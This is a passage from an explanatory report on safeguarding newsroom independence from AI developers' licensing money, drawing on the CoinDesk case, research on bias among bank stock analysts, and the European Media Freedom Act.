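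Journalists at CoinDesk suspected that Farley intervened because Tron was a major sponsor of the site's main conference, but nobody has confirmed this. They asked him to restore the article with an editor's note (Fortune, 2024), and Murray resigned. On 20 December Bullish dismissed CoinDesk's editor-in-chief and two deputies, one of whom oversaw ethics and standards. CoinDesk's chief executive told staff the aim was to cut costs and raise productivity, and repeated the commitment to "journalistic independence".

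The layoffs could have been about money, but removing the article was a clear failure of the firewall. Roush (2024) reports in *Upset CoinDesk staffers send letter to owner* that staff told Farley in a letter that CoinDesk was no longer an independent subsidiary and that Bullish had "fully absorbed" it. An independence policy that depends on the owner's restraint offers little protection when the owner wants to intervene.

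The policy and the committee did make the intervention more embarrassing. Murray's resignation was newsworthy because his role was to guarantee independence, and Bullish was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But journalists could protest only because they knew about the article, and a version of it was still on Yahoo News. If an editor had rejected the idea before anyone wrote it, there would have been no article to remove, and perhaps no one would have resigned.

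### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Investment banks have a conflict of interest much like a newspaper's. Their analysts tell investors which companies' shares to buy or sell, while their bankers earn fees by helping those companies raise money and buy other businesses. A company that dislikes an analyst's report can take its business to another bank. In 2003, after investigations into biased research from the internet boom, 12 banks settled with American regulators, paying fines and agreeing to separate research from banking. New rules for the whole industry took effect around the same time.

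Robert Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's current rules stop bankers from reading draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and stop analysts from soliciting banking business. The settlement went further by requiring a chaperone for every communication between analysts and bankers.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after these changes. Positive recommendations became rarer and more informative. Analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations about it.

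After the reforms, neutral and negative recommendations became more common but less informative, and recommendations as a whole gave investors less information than before. The separation of analysts from bankers may not be the only cause, because many firms switched from five ratings to three at the same time, and a three-point scale can't convey as much.

A later study, covering 1998 to 2009, found that the improvement depended on the bank. Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller compared each analyst's rating of a company with the median rating from all analysts who covered it (summarised in Larocque, 2017, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*). If most analysts rated a share "hold" but those whose banks worked for the company tended to rate it "buy", the difference would indicate bias.

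At the 12 banks in the settlement, this bias fell by as much as 81%. Other large banks, which had to follow only the industry-wide rules, still showed strong bias, giving clients more positive ratings and fewer negative ones.

The two studies partly disagree, since Kadan and colleagues found no remaining bias in positive recommendations. They may have missed some because they looked at fewer kinds of business. An earlier conference paper by Wang and Kadan, also titled *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, counted a bank as connected to a company if it had helped sell the company's shares. Larocque and her colleagues also counted banks that had handled the company's debt or advised on its mergers.

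The 81% figure may reflect more than the firewall, because the same 12 banks had also paid fines and gone through a public scandal. Larocque thinks they had more to lose from biased research after that. Habit also seems to have mattered, since the remaining bias at these banks came from analysts hired before the settlement, while those hired later showed none. At the other banks, both groups were biased.

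Favouritism may also have taken a less visible form. After the settlement, analysts began naming a few shares as "top picks", and they were more likely to choose their banks' clients, according to *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*. The picks were still more valuable to investors than ordinary "buy" ratings, so favouritism doesn't fully explain them.

In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to end the settlement's special restrictions (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*), and a court approved the change. Cook argues that FINRA's rules, which also apply to more than 250 other firms, are enough alone. Larocque's results suggest otherwise, but the data end in 2009, and FINRA has added to its rules since. Researchers can now check whether bias returns at the banks that no longer face the extra restrictions.

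Of these findings, the analysts' reluctance to be negative probably applies best to newsrooms. An analyst who withholds a "sell" rating is in a similar position to an editor who decides that a critical story about OpenAI isn't quite ready, and separating the departments didn't remove the analysts' reluctance. The finding about new analysts is more encouraging, because it suggests that a newsroom could change its habits by hiring and training people who have never had to consider what the business side wants.

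The large drop in bias is less likely to carry over to newsrooms. A regulator can fine a bank whose analysts break the rules, but American courts would be very unlikely to let a regulator police a newspaper's editorial decisions. Analysts' ratings are also public and easy to compare with one another, but nobody publishes similar ratings of how newspapers covered an AI incident.

Publishers could still copy the rules about pay. If an editor's bonus depends on the parent company's profit, and licence fees are nearly all profit, the editor gains when OpenAI renews its licence. A publisher could base the bonus on something else without giving up the deal.

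### Competition and varied revenue

An outlet can also protect itself by relying less on money from the companies it covers. The research on car recalls and mutual funds suggests that advertisers have less influence where several newspapers compete and where an outlet depends on them less, though neither result comes from an experiment.

Research on stock analysts offers some further support. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sellside Research*, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues examined recommendations from 1994 to 2000, before the settlement. Analysts were more positive than their peers when their bank had business with the company, and less positive when large professional investors held its shares. Those investors pay commissions and rate analysts' performance, so an analyst who misled them risked losing money and standing. Subscribers might protect a newsroom in the same way, but they can't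 check a story that never ran, while professional investors can check a recommendation against the share price.

Varied revenue protects stories about one funder better than stories that affect all of them. Suppose a small newsroom gets $200,000 a year from OpenAI, and a damaging story would raise the chance of losing that money by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is $10,000. If four AI developers each paid $50,000 instead, a story about OpenAI would put only one payment at risk, and the expected loss would be $2,500 (5% of $50,000). But an article supporting a safety law that all four oppose could offend all of them, and the expected loss would return to $10,000.

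Competition has the same limit, because it helps little when one developer pays all the competitors.

### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) legally requires some of these protections. Under Article 6, media companies must tell their audience who owns them, including indirect owners with influence over strategy, and how much state advertising they receive each year. National authorities must build databases of this information. One purpose of these rules is to reduce the risk of interference with editors, according to MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers*.

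Companies that publish news must also take steps to keep editorial decisions independent and to disclose conflicts of interest that might affect their coverage. But they can choose the steps they consider appropriate, and editors' freedom applies within the outlet's established editorial line. This law would probably allow an owner to change that line, as Jeff Bezos did at The Washington Post's opinion section.

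A French newspaper wouldn't have to list OpenAI's payments alongside its owners, because a licensing deal is neither ownership nor state advertising. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest probably covers the deal, but Article 6 doesn't require the newspaper to reveal the amount.

No published study appears to have measured the Act's effect on coverage. The Act came into force in May 2024 but became fully applicable only on 8 August 2025 (Lacourt, 2025, *The European Media Freedom Act becomes applicable*). Liberties, a network of European civil liberties groups, found in 2026 that most member states had stalled in implementing it. If some countries enforce the Act years before others, researchers could compare how coverage of newspapers' owners and business partners changes in each country.

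### Which practices have evidence behind them?

The table sets out the evidence for each practice and how a newsroom with an AI deal could use it.

| Practice | Evidence | Measured effect | Relevance to AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate revenue staff from editorial staff, with penalties for breaches | Stock analysts at 12 American banks | Bias fell by up to 81%, though fines and scandal may explain part of it | Keep licensing staff away from drafts and editors' pay |
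| Rely on general industry rules | Stock analysts at other large banks | Strong bias remained until at least 2009 | A voluntary code for publishers may do little |
| Give an outside committee a veto over editors' appointment and removal | The Wall Street Journal | No direct measure; front-page politics rose by 10 to 15 points relative to the Times without a clear breach | Protects an editor who resists pressure over a deal, but not one who gives in |
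| Promise independence and leave the owner to keep the promise | CoinDesk | One case, in which the owner had an article removed | A similar risk at outlets that AI developers own |
| Compete with other newsrooms | Car recalls in American newspapers | Roughly no advertising effect in areas with more than two newspapers | Weaker if one developer pays all the competitors |
| Limit any one payer's share of revenue | Finance magazines and newspapers | Favouritism only at the magazines, which depended more on the advertisers | Most useful to small newsrooms with one large grant |
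| Require outlets by law to disclose owners and conflicts of interest | European Media Freedom Act | None measured yet | Probably covers licensing deals, but not their value |
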